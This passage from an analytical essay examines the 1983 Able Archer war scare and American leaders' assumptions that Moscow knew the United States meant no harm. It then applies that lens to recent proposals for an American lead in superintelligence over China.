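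During Able Archer, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Jones and colleagues list more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights and a halt to all other flying from 4 to 10 November. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, intelligence chief for the U.S. Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the alert and decided not to respond with an alert of his own.

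### Why American analysts discounted the fear

In May and again in August 1984, American intelligence agencies told the president that Soviet leaders saw no "genuine danger" of a clash with the United States in the near future. The agencies judged that Soviet statements to the contrary were propaganda. Fritz Ermarth, the national intelligence officer for the Soviet Union, wrote the May estimate and thought the Soviets were "just rattling their pots and pans".

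The analysts had good reason to be suspicious, because Moscow was campaigning to keep the new missiles out of Western Europe and frightened Europeans would have helped that campaign. Some American officials also suspected the British Foreign Office of using the scare to make Reagan soften his language and delay the missiles. When the British ambassador raised the danger at the State Department, the department's intelligence bureau prepared a sceptical account intended to discourage him.

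Other American officials took the fear more seriously. In June 1984 the national intelligence officer for warning sent the CIA's director a memorandum describing worrying signs. The director passed it to Reagan, who called the signs "really scary". The August estimate nevertheless repeated May's conclusion almost word for word.

Perroots still thought the agencies were wrong when he retired in January 1989, and sent senior officials a letter about it. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, then reviewed hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It finished *The Soviet "War Scare"* in February 1990, but the report remained secret until October 2015.

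The Board concluded that Soviet leaders had thought the balance of power was turning against them and that an American first strike was becoming more likely. It said the president had received assessments that understated the risk, and that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. It also said that some of the evidence had been available in 1984. The agencies knew then, for example, that the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence had told subordinates they must work to prevent an American surprise attack, and that Soviet missile submarines had gone to shorter readiness times.

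The Board objected more to the agencies' method than to their conclusion. It conceded that an analyst in 1984 might reasonably have thought propaganda or a Kremlin power struggle the most likely explanation. But it thought the estimates should have set out each explanation with its probability and the danger of wrongly rejecting it. The Board gave no numbers, so suppose, for illustration, that there was only a 10 percent chance that the fear was real. Precautions would still have been worthwhile if ignoring a real fear did more than nine times as much harm as taking precautions against a false one, since the expected harms are equal at nine times (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). With nuclear war at risk, the ratio was surely much higher.

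### Where certainty about NATO's intentions came in

The Board named mirror imaging as one of the risks analysts run when they try to reach a single strong conclusion. It added that it would be "an especially grave error" to assume that, because Americans know they will not start a third world war, the next leaders of the Kremlin will believe it too. That assumption is the second step of the four-step reasoning, in nearly the same words. But the Board wrote this in 1990, when nobody knew who would next hold power in Moscow, and was warning about future leaders. Jones and colleagues present the sentence as a finding about the analysts of 1984, which is a stronger claim than the Board made.

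The evidence that this assumption affected the 1984 estimates is therefore indirect. The analysts did not argue in any published conclusion that Soviet leaders were calm because the United States meant no harm. But they made a confident claim about what Soviet leaders perceived when, by the Board's account, the United States knew very little about how those leaders made decisions. Their confidence must have come partly from something other than evidence about Soviet decision-making. Plausible sources are their knowledge that NATO was not planning an attack and their suspicion of Soviet propaganda.

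The Board also complained that the assessments never led the United States to re-examine the military and intelligence activities that Moscow might see as preparations for war. Officials who know that an exercise is only an exercise may not think to ask how it looks from outside. Even the CIA officials who later agreed that the Soviet alert had been worrisome called the exercise that caused it "a routine NATO command post and communications exercise", which is how it looked to the people who had planned it.

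Some American operations were meant to unsettle the Soviet Union. In *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer judged that observers who attributed the Soviet war scare to genuine fear were closer to the truth than those who attributed it to disinformation. He found that Moscow was also reacting to American-led naval and air operations near Soviet borders, including psychological warfare missions that used deception to defeat Soviet early warning systems. An analyst who knew only that no attack was planned did not know everything the Soviets were reacting to.

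A few officials did consider how exercises looked to Moscow. By March 1984, some thought it would be wise to tell the Soviets about future nuclear exercises in advance. Colin Powell, then military assistant to the defense secretary, warned that another exercise that year might suggest an intention to use nuclear weapons.

### The case against a near miss

Miles argues that the 1984 estimate was right and the Board wrong. He grants that Soviet leaders were anxious about American power, but finds no evidence that they expected an attack in November 1983 or considered striking first.

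Miles first questions the sources. The story comes largely from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He said he had seen urgent telegrams from Moscow on 8 or 9 November reporting an alert at American bases. Nobody has found these telegrams in an archive, and KGB officers then serving in Washington do not remember them. The documents Gordievsky smuggled out prove that RYaN existed, but do not connect it with Able Archer. KGB stations also had to report alarming rumours even if they did not believe them, so he may have mistaken a rumour for Moscow's opinion. Most of the other evidence is American, and Miles points out that an American's belief that the Soviets were frightened does not show that they were.

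He also argues that RYaN was too undeveloped to frighten anyone. In 1983 it was a research project at a KGB institute, whose staff were still arguing over what to measure. They did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that the fundamental decisions had not yet been made. Wolf considered the project a waste of time.

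Warsaw Pact officers knew a good deal about the exercise in advance. An East German military briefing described the script accurately and noted that it did not reflect NATO's actual view of the international situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to the test signals on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order.

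Soviet leaders did not act as though they had just escaped a war. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic matters. Although General Secretary Yuri Andropov was too ill to attend, his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits to his bedside. In September, when a satellite warning system falsely reported American missiles in flight, the duty officer dismissed the alarm and the General Staff immediately accepted his judgement. Former officials, including the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later denied that Moscow had expected a surprise attack.

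Finally, Miles says that the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise script turned to nuclear weapons. This would be odd for anyone who feared that the exercise was cover for a real strike. But the timing is less certain than he makes it sound. Elsewhere in the article he says the part involving nuclear use ran from 7 to 11 November, and Jones and colleagues say the halt in Soviet flying lasted until 10 November.

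Some of the testimony can also be read another way. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior member of the General Staff at the time, told an interviewer that he did not remember Able Archer, but that the Soviet side had considered Autumn Forge and its troop airlift the most dangerous exercises. The National Security Archive infers that Soviet officers may not have remembered Able Archer because the name was unfamiliar, not because they saw no danger. A General Staff journal article from February 1984 said that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to distinguish from preparation for large-scale aggression. Such an article could also serve as propaganda, although this one was confidential.

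Miles makes a strong case that no Soviet leader was close to ordering a nuclear strike, but his evidence suggests that they still thought the United States meant them harm. In July 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told East Germany's security chief that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough military superiority to put the Soviet Union in checkmate without fighting. If he still believed this in 1983, Ermarth was right that he saw no imminent danger, but an American who concluded that Andropov felt safe from the United States would have been badly wrong. In Miles's account, NATO's good intentions also did little to keep Moscow calm. The Soviets had a spy in NATO headquarters, an accurate account of the script and a way of listening to the alliance's nuclear communications.

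### What reviews of failures can show

Most reviews begin with a failure, so they show little about how often the same reasoning succeeds. Suppose analysts rely on mirror imaging in 60 of every 100 estimates, and it has no effect on their accuracy. If 10 of the 100 fail, a reviewer who studies only those will find mirror imaging in about six, and may well name it as the main cause. Before the missiles appeared in Cuba, CIA director John McCone suspected they were coming because he thought the new anti-aircraft batteries there were guarding something valuable. He was also guessing what a sensible Soviet planner would do, but his guess was correct and nobody ordered a review of it.

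Reviewers also know the outcome. In his chapter on hindsight, Heuer argues that people who investigate a failure usually overestimate how foreseeable it was. In the experiments he cites, people could not set aside their knowledge of the outcome even when researchers asked them to. The Board admitted that some of its confidence came from information that nobody in Washington had in 1984.

A diagnosis of mirror imaging can also fit almost any wrong forecast. Reviewers could say that analysts in 1962 failed to predict Soviet missiles in Cuba because they assumed Khrushchev would be as cautious as an American leader. But the United States had put missiles in Turkey, next to the Soviet Union, so an analyst who expected Moscow to act as Washington had would have predicted missiles in Cuba. If that prediction had been wrong, reviewers could have called it mirror imaging too. A fairer test would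 examine what analysts wrote, before the outcome was known, about their rival's view of the United States, and would include both correct and incorrect estimates.

The war scare is harder to judge than the other two cases. Photographs disproved the Cuba estimate, and nuclear explosions disproved the forecasts about India, but no event in 1983 or 1984 revealed what Soviet leaders believed. The KGB's archives have never been generally open to scholars. In 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages on Able Archer, including Perroots's letter, from the online edition of its official history, although the National Security Archive has republished them.

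## American leaders who expected Moscow to know they meant no harm

In the American estimates of 1984, analysts never explained why they were so sure that Soviet leaders felt safe. President Harry Truman in 1945 and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in 1959 were more explicit, saying that others knew the United States meant no harm. President Ronald Reagan later admitted that he had taken this for granted. Soviet documents and memoirs give some idea of what Moscow thought, but they can't show whether the Americans believed what they said, because a politician has good reasons to claim that everyone trusts his country even when he doubts it.

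### Truman and the atomic monopoly

On October 27, 1945, when the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, Truman gave a speech on foreign policy in New York's Central Park. He said that American possession of the bomb posed "no threat to any nation", according to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive. He called it a sacred trust. Time's *The Presidency Power Peace* quotes him as adding that because Americans loved peace, "the thoughtful people of the world know that that trust will not be violated".

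Truman did not mention Moscow in that sentence, but if thoughtful people knew that America could be trusted with the bomb, then Soviet leaders who doubted it were either not thinking enough or pretending. This is close to the third tenet of naive realism. His only evidence was the American love of peace, which foreign governments could not inspect, though they could see the fleet. He gave the speech as part of the Navy Day celebrations. According to the Truman Library Institute's *Navy Day 1945*, five million people lined the New York waterfront for the occasion, and more than 150 ships lay in ports around the country.

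On 11 September, Truman's secretary of war, Henry Stimson, warned him about how the bomb would look from Moscow. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson described the bomb as now dominating relations with Russia. He thought Soviet distrust would grow if the Americans simply went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", and he wanted to approach Moscow directly, after talking to the British. After a cabinet meeting on 21 September, another adviser supported him in a memorandum published by the U.S. Department of State. The adviser suggested that the United States might stop making atomic weapons if Russia and Britain promised not to make any, and might also impound the bombs it had.

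Stimson had taken a very different view in July. In a paper he gave Truman during the Potsdam conference, he advised going slowly with any disclosure about the bomb until the Soviet Union put its proposed constitution into effect. He wanted to explore how the American head start could help remove the "basic difficulties" between the two countries, by which he meant mainly the lack of freedom under Soviet rule. At least one senior American had therefore hoped to use the bomb to change how the Soviet Union governed itself, so Soviet leaders had reason to fear that kind of pressure.

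Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, told Truman in a memorandum of 25 September 1945 that Moscow must regard the joint American, British and Canadian work on the bomb as proof of a combination against it, and would make every effort to recover the power it had lost. The memorandum shows that he could imagine Soviet fear, yet in 1949 he told senators that only the guilty could fear NATO. Either he had changed his mind about what frightened Moscow, or his testimony was partly a performance.

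### Who should disarm first

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control of atomic energy to a United Nations commission. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan that put the steps in nearly the opposite order.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | An international authority takes control of all dangerous atomic activity and sends inspectors into every country | Every country agrees not to make or use atomic weapons |
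| Then | The authority shows that its controls work, with punishments that no veto can block | Countries destroy their existing bombs within three months |
| Last | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and hands over its remaining knowledge | Countries work out detailed controls, and Moscow keeps its veto in the Security Council |

The American and Soviet governments each wanted the other to take the risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

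Each side could prefer its own plan without misperceiving anything. American officials who understood Soviet fears might still have refused to exchange bombs for a promise they could not verify. But Baruch's plan set no date for the United States to give up its bombs, so the Soviet Union would have had to trust American intentions for an unknown number of years. The United States also kept making bombs during the talks, and tested one over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll less than three weeks after Baruch's speech. The commission approved his plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan got no further.

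Stalin had made the Soviet bomb project an emergency priority in August 1945, before he could have heard Truman's assurance or Baruch's offer. The historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) cites a second-hand account in which Stalin told the physicist Igor Kurchatov that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. Holloway concludes that Stalin feared the Americans would use the bomb as leverage in the postwar settlement, but did not expect an early atomic attack. Andropov, similarly, later feared being forced to give in more than he feared war.

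Stalin's private letters show the same suspicion. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) quotes the historian Vladimir Pechatnov's summary of letters between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in the autumn of 1945. The two men saw the British and Americans as at best rivals and at worst hidden enemies, who understood only firmness and strength. Around the time Truman spoke in Central Park, Stalin was privately writing the opposite of what thoughtful people supposedly knew.

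### Dulles on what Khrushchev knew

Dulles made a more direct claim about Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. While preparing for his July 1959 visit to Moscow, Vice President Richard Nixon asked Dulles what to tell Khrushchev. According to Nixon's memoir *Six Crises* (1962), Dulles, who was dying of cancer, said that Khrushchev did not need convincing of America's good intentions because he already knew that the Americans were not aggressors and did not threaten Soviet security. Dulles said Khrushchev needed to learn that the Americans understood him too.

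This version depends on Nixon's memory. An aide's summary of Dulles's advice, written on 20 April 1959 and published in the U.S. Department of State's official document collection, *FRUS, 1958-60*, concerns Berlin. Khrushchev was demanding that the Western allies leave West Berlin, and Dulles thought Nixon should call the city a test case. Dulles reasoned that the city was "in fact no threat to the Soviet empire", so Soviet leaders who sincerely wanted peaceful coexistence could hardly insist that the allies go. Their demand strongly suggested to him that they did not want coexistence at all.

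The summary doesn't cover what Khrushchev knew, but Dulles's conclusion depends on it. If Khrushchev thought West Berlin was dangerous, he could have wanted both coexistence and an allied withdrawal. He had some grounds for thinking so, because large numbers of East Germans were leaving for the West through the city, although it posed no threat of invasion. Jervis argues that Khrushchev's main aims in Berlin were to strengthen the East German government, limit American subversion in Eastern Europe and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands.

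Others who advised Nixon did not share Dulles's confidence. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Eisenhower about the trip in July 1959, and according to the State Department's volume, one of the points he stressed was Khrushchev's "intense suspicion of the West." Nixon himself cannot have fully accepted what Dulles told him, because he told Eisenhower that he hoped to correct some of Khrushchev's misconceptions, especially the idea that ordinary Americans wanted peace and their leaders did not.

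In Foreign Affairs' *On peaceful coexistence* (1959), Khrushchev reminded American readers that foreigners had once tried to "strangle the unwanted infant in the cradle", meaning the intervention against the new Soviet state after 1917, in which American troops took part. He was writing for the public and had good reason to make his country look wronged, but he also talked about mistrust in private. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told Eisenhower that when one side explained its position, the other suspected it of thinking something different. He said they probably could not take each other's word yet and would have to build trust.

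In the memoirs published in the West as *Khrushchev Remembers* (1970), Khrushchev gave Dulles credit for never stepping over the brink of war that Dulles talked about so much. Dulles may therefore have been right that Khrushchev did not expect an American attack. His claim that Khrushchev saw no threat to Soviet security is weaker, because a government can fear a revolution at home or the loss of an ally without expecting an attack.

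### Holsti's study of Dulles

The political scientist Ole Holsti (1962) studied Dulles's reasoning more systematically in *The belief system and national images*, a content analysis of more than 400 of Dulles's speeches, press conferences and other public statements as secretary of state. Holsti measured how Dulles described the Soviet Union in four respects: how hostile its policy was, how strong it was, how successful it was, and how good or bad it was in general. He then compared the results over successive periods.

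If Dulles had judged the Soviet Union by its behaviour, his general opinion of it should have improved when he thought its policy had become less hostile, but it hardly changed. Instead, he tended to describe the country as weaker and less successful at those times, and so treated conciliatory acts as signs of trouble at home. In 1956, for example, the Soviet Union announced a large cut in its armed forces. When a reporter asked Dulles whether he would prefer the men to stay in uniform, he said he would rather have them standing guard than making atomic bombs.

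If Dulles thought Moscow already saw America as harmless, he could not explain a Soviet concession as relief at friendlier American behaviour, and Soviet weakness was the obvious alternative. Holsti's finding doesn't show that Dulles did think this.

The study is limited to what Dulles said in public. He needed Congress and the European allies to keep paying for defence, and praise for Soviet moderation would not have helped. He could also have been right about some concessions, since a government in economic difficulty does sometimes cut its army to save money.

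In May 1953, according to an article in Papers Past, Dulles said that Russia could end the "stalemate of distrust" by bringing about peace in Korea, stopping the attack on Laos and agreeing to a treaty on Austria, which the wartime allies still occupied. An armistice ended the fighting in Korea that July, and the Soviet Union signed the Austrian treaty two years later. But by Holsti's measure, Dulles's general opinion of the Soviet Union stayed about as low as before.

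Other evidence suggests that Dulles was less rigid. In the speech reported in Time's *Foreign Relations Invitation to Division*, he distinguished between Soviet leaders who cared mainly about their country's security and welfare and those who wanted to use its power for world communism. He was more hopeful in private. In *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower*, he noted that Soviet citizens now had more personal security and intellectual freedom, and thought this improved the chances of peace. He even suggested that each side might slow the arms race on its own, without a formal agreement. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, concludes that Eisenhower and Dulles did not revise their view of the Soviet Union until 1956, three years after Stalin's death.

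### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

Reagan thought America's conduct during its atomic monopoly proved its good intentions. In April 1981, he wrote to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that the United States alone had nuclear weapons and an undamaged industrial economy after the Second World War. He argued that nobody could have stopped it if it had wanted to dominate the world, but it had helped other countries rebuild instead.

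Reagan's argument in his letter to Brezhnev is better than Truman's appeal to the American love of peace, because it refers to something the United States could have done and didn't. But it would not have impressed someone who remembered the period as Stalin saw it. The Americans had few bombs in the first years after the war, and Stalin had feared political pressure more than conquest. The letter matters here mainly because it was private, so Reagan was not trying to win votes when he told Brezhnev that America's record spoke for itself.

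On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which aimed to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. In the same speech he said that the United States would never be an aggressor, but conceded that defences combined with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy. He therefore had some idea how Moscow might react. Six days later he told reporters that a future president could offer the system to the Soviet Union, to show that neither side needed its missiles any more.

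An imperfect shield is more useful to a country that strikes first than to one that waits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side has 10,000 warheads and an American shield stops 80 percent of incoming warheads.

- If the Soviet Union strikes first with everything, 10,000 × 0.2 = 2,000 warheads get through.
- If the United States strikes first and destroys 90 percent of the Soviet warheads, the Soviet Union can fire back with 1,000, and 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 get through.

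Two hundred warheads would still be a catastrophe, but the shield helps an attacker survive retaliation far more than it protects a victim. Within days of Reagan's speech, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov called the programme an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union in the face of the American nuclear threat. Sharing the shield would have met this objection, because an American first strike would then have had to get through a Soviet shield too. Reagan's offer to share it therefore addressed a real fear, provided the Soviet government believed he would keep his word.

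Reagan repeated his offer to share missile defense technology at his first summit with Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in 1985, but Gorbachev did not find it credible, according to the Nuclear Museum. When they met again at Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev told him, "I don't believe you're going to share it," according to the New York Times account quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan’s Parting Shot*. In the published records of the summit, Gorbachev explained that the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment or dairy machinery with the Soviet Union, so he could hardly expect it to share its most advanced weapons technology.

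Reagan also faced a commitment problem. He would leave office in January 1989, and nobody expected a working shield until long after that, so he could not promise what a later president or Congress would do with it. Gorbachev could have believed Reagan was sincere and still turned down the offer.

The summit failed over what the Americans could do in the meantime. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986) gives the last American proposal. For ten years, both sides would stay in the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, but continue the research, development and testing that it permitted. Gorbachev wanted to keep this work in the laboratory, and told reporters afterwards that it would "take a madman" to accept the American terms, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. (American officials wrote two versions of their own record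 of that session. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1986), which describes one of them, finds this unusual and suspects that they were worried about how people would later interpret the summit.)

The next day, in his televised *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986), Reagan called the proposal "the most sweeping and generous arms control proposal in history". It would have eliminated every ballistic missile on both sides by 1996. Reactive devaluation may partly explain Gorbachev's refusal, but even without that bias he could have worried about a world in which the missiles were gone and only the Americans had a shield.

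Gorbachev may have exaggerated his alarm about SDI at Reykjavik to get better terms. Soviet scientists had told him that decoys and extra warheads could defeat a missile shield for much less than it would cost to build. The National Security Archive reads notes from a Politburo meeting on 30 October as showing that he had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula for further research. If so, he changed his position within three weeks, without new evidence that the Americans would share what they built. SDI evidently worried him less than he had suggested, though he could still have disbelieved Reagan's offer to share the technology.

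### Explanations other than bias

The simplest alternative explanation is that these leaders were speaking to Americans, and it fits Truman best. He was addressing a victorious public that wanted its troops home, on a holiday honouring the navy, and no president would have told that crowd that the bomb threatened an ally. Reagan's talk of a generous proposal was also meant for American viewers. He had domestic reasons to protect SDI at Reykjavik too. According to an aide quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1986), he told Gorbachev there that he had promised the American people not to give it up. But a domestic audience doesn't explain what Dulles said privately to Nixon, or what Reagan wrote to Brezhnev.

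Soviet aims explain the conflict better than they explain the American leaders' statements. Jervis doubts that anything short of an American withdrawal from Western Europe would have made Stalin feel secure. Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home, and he took advantage of opportunities to expand in Iran, Turkey and Korea. Jervis thinks the United States could have done more to ease Soviet fears of its nuclear monopoly, but he can't imagine any reasonable effort that would have persuaded Stalin to go without a bomb. Khrushchev told Soviet leaders in 1957 that Stalin's short-sighted policies had driven Turkey and Iran to side with the United States and Britain.

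If Jervis is right, Truman lost little by ignoring Stimson. Truman's claim could still be false, since a leader whom nobody can reassure is very unlikely to know that America means no harm. Dulles's claim has the same weakness, because evidence that Khrushchev wanted to spread communism doesn't show that he felt safe.

Khrushchev seems to have made a similar assumption about his own country. At their 1961 meeting in Vienna, President Kennedy complained to him that the Soviet Union was trying to eliminate free systems in countries friendly to the United States. Khrushchev replied that this was a misunderstanding, and that the Soviet Union did not impose its system on anyone but merely taught, as a scientific matter, that communism would triumph everywhere. In the American record, which Jervis quotes at length, Khrushchev appears not to see why predicting the other side's disappearance would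 sound like a threat, especially from a government that was helping to bring it about.

Some leaders may also have understood Soviet fear and accepted it as a consequence of seeking security, as in Van Evera's tragic spiral. Acheson's memorandum of September 1945 comes close to that position, and Baruch's order of steps is consistent with it. But in a passage from his 1976 book, copied into the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki (study notes by American military students), Jervis wrote that postwar American statesmen had failed to see that their country's power was a standing threat to much of the world, even when they used it for others' good. Critics have made the same complaint about British naval policy before 1914 and about NATO enlargement.

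Jervis's charge that American leaders expected Moscow to know they meant no harm doesn't apply to all of them. Acheson and Stimson both told the president in writing how the bomb would look to Moscow, while the president told a crowd that there was no problem. A historian who quotes only the speeches will therefore overestimate how many officials failed to see the problem.

### What changed Reagan's mind

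Reagan is the only one of the three who later described the assumption as a mistake. In his memoir, *An American Life* (1990), he wrote that in his first years in office he and many of his colleagues assumed the Russians considered an American first strike unthinkable. He had always felt that America's actions made its moral character clear to anyone. Then he learned that many senior Soviet officials were genuinely afraid of the United States. "Perhaps this shouldn't have surprised me, but it did," he wrote, and at first he had trouble accepting his own conclusion.

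Memoirs are weak evidence of what someone believed years earlier, and Reagan, who wrote this one with a professional writer's help as the Cold War was ending, had a happy story to tell. But the letter to Brezhnev supports his account of what he believed in 1981, and his diary supports his account of the change. On 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer 83 ended, he wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. He had recognised the fear but still found it absurd, and went on to ask what the Soviets had that anyone would want.

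Reagan credited the change to his dealings with Soviet leaders and with other heads of state who knew them, including Mika Špiljak, the president of Yugoslavia. When Špiljak visited the White House in February 1984, Reagan asked him about the Soviet Union and recorded in his diary Špiljak's answer that the Soviets were expansionist but also insecure and truly frightened of the United States. This is the combination of greed and fear that Glaser thinks the usual models leave out. Špiljak was a communist, but his country had broken with Moscow, so Reagan could not easily dismiss his view as Soviet propaganda.

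Other experiences that autumn made nuclear war seem more real to Reagan. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it left him greatly depressed. A Pentagon briefing on American war plans followed a few weeks later. Both gave him more reason to care what Soviet leaders believed, though neither gave him any evidence of it. The political scientist Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), argues that the events of late 1983 account for the more conciliatory policy he announced the following January, more than a year before Gorbachev came to power. Reagan was also about to run for re-election, and many voters were worried about war, which could explain the January speech but not his diary entry in November.

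By the time Reagan went to Reykjavik, he had known for almost three years that Soviet leaders feared an American attack, and he offered to share SDI partly to ease that fear. But he expected Gorbachev to take his word that a future American government would hand over its most advanced defences.

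## What AI companies and national-security authors expect rivals to do

Reagan wanted to build a missile shield and then share it. Since 2024, several writers on artificial intelligence have proposed something similar for *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They want the United States and its allies to get well ahead of China, and some would then offer China security and a share of the benefits.

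A plan of this kind may or may not assume that China knows America means no harm. To tell which, it helps to ask how big a lead the authors want, how they expect China to respond, why China would go along, and how China could check that the Americans were keeping their promises.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a deal with China in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Between those last two, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), a policy paper about two possible futures, one with a large American lead and one with almost none.

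Other authors wrote from outside the companies. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, modelled his *Chips for Peace* (2024) on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists government measures; two researchers at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, led the work. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) on the expectation that rivals would resist.

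| Text | Lead sought | Expected response | Why the rival would accept | What would let it check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner | About two years | Races and may attempt sabotage, then accepts a deal | No alternative, plus noninterference and shared benefits | Nothing named |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | A clear advantage for democracies, perhaps temporary | Gives up competing once isolated | Benefits, and a stronger opponent | Nothing named |
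| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | "Predominance" for democracies | Keeps developing AI, and democracies contain it | Not addressed | Nothing named |
| Anthropic, *2028* | 12 to 24 months | Falls behind, is deterred, and cooperates on some issues | American leverage | Nothing named |
| Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Enough to let democracies slow down safely | May negotiate limits | Shared risks and American leverage | Verification, still to be worked out |
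| O'Keefe | A lead for an American-led coalition | Joins, or fails to undercut the coalition | Shared benefits | Members' own safety laws |
| *AI Action Plan* | Global dominance | Goes on competing | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Fist and colleagues | A longer American lead | Negotiates | American leverage | New verification technology |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | None large enough to dominate | Sabotages any bid for dominance | Fear of sabotage in return | Spying on each other's projects |

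### A promise from the winner

Aschenbrenner would make his offer once it was clear that the United States would win. He expects that China would then know it had lost and that "their only option is to come to the table". China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence, and in return the United States would share the technology's peaceful benefits and guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs.

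He is frank about how weak China would be by then, writing of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." He compares the gap to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its missiles and submarines.

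A government in that position could not make the Americans keep their promise. Aschenbrenner would not rely on promises himself. Elsewhere in the chapter, he rejects an early treaty between the two countries because either could gain a huge advantage by secretly starting a crash programme, and he thinks that temptation would be too great for any such arrangement to last. After an American victory, the United States could break its guarantee openly. He also writes that anyone who wields superintelligence will find it hard to resist "the terrible temptation to use this power", and he hopes that Americans will resist it by relying on the wisdom of the men who wrote their Constitution. Many Americans would share that hope, but under his deal China's independence would depend on it coming true.

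He cites nuclear nonproliferation as a precedent, in which the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb. That precedent fits small countries better than it fits a rival. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union and China had both tested nuclear weapons, and the treaty let its nuclear-armed members keep theirs. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States did ask the Soviet Union to give up its nuclear programme while America still had bombs, and the Soviet Union refused.

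### Leverage and containment

Amodei's 2024 proposal depends less on a single bargain. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, deny them to adversaries and build military superiority, which he called the stick. It would also offer a carrot, a share of AI's benefits, to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same terms than fighting a stronger opponent. He thought this could at best lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently dominant.

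In 1991 the Soviet Union collapsed and its Communist Party lost power. Amodei was writing for readers who remember that year as a victory for freedom, but China's Communist leaders could easily take the phrase as a description of what would happen to them. The text doesn't show whether he considered how they would read it.

*The Adolescence of Technology* makes no offer to China. Amodei argues that democracies should not sell the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) chips or the machines that make them. He writes that a coalition with predominance in powerful AI could defend itself against autocracies and also "contain them and limit their AI totalitarian abuses". He wants democratic intelligence services to be able to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises what he calls a stronger version of his position, that autocracy may be an unacceptable form of government once powerful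 AI exists.

These aims conflict with the guarantee of noninterference that Aschenbrenner would offer. The two men don't speak for each other or for the American government, so neither is being inconsistent. But a Chinese official judging an American promise of noninterference would probably read both, and would have to work out which of them a future administration would follow.

In its May paper, Anthropic asks for an American lead over China of 12 to 24 months in AI, and says American systems are now at least several months ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at about six or seven months. By that estimate, Anthropic wants to make the lead roughly two to four times as long. Anthropic imagines that by 2028 this lead has become "a powerful deterrent to aggression" and a source of leverage to "incentivize cooperation from Beijing" on AI governance,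 strategic competition and trade. It also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and expects those talks to go best when America is far ahead.

Chinese companies might respond to tighter controls by building their own chips, smuggling American ones or finding more efficient methods, but Anthropic argues in the paper that none of this would close the gap. The paper doesn't discuss how the Chinese government or army might respond to falling one or two years behind. Deterrence and leverage work only if the weaker side thinks restraint will keep it safe. If a government expected others to attack it or try to overthrow it no matter what it did, it would have little reason to hold back.

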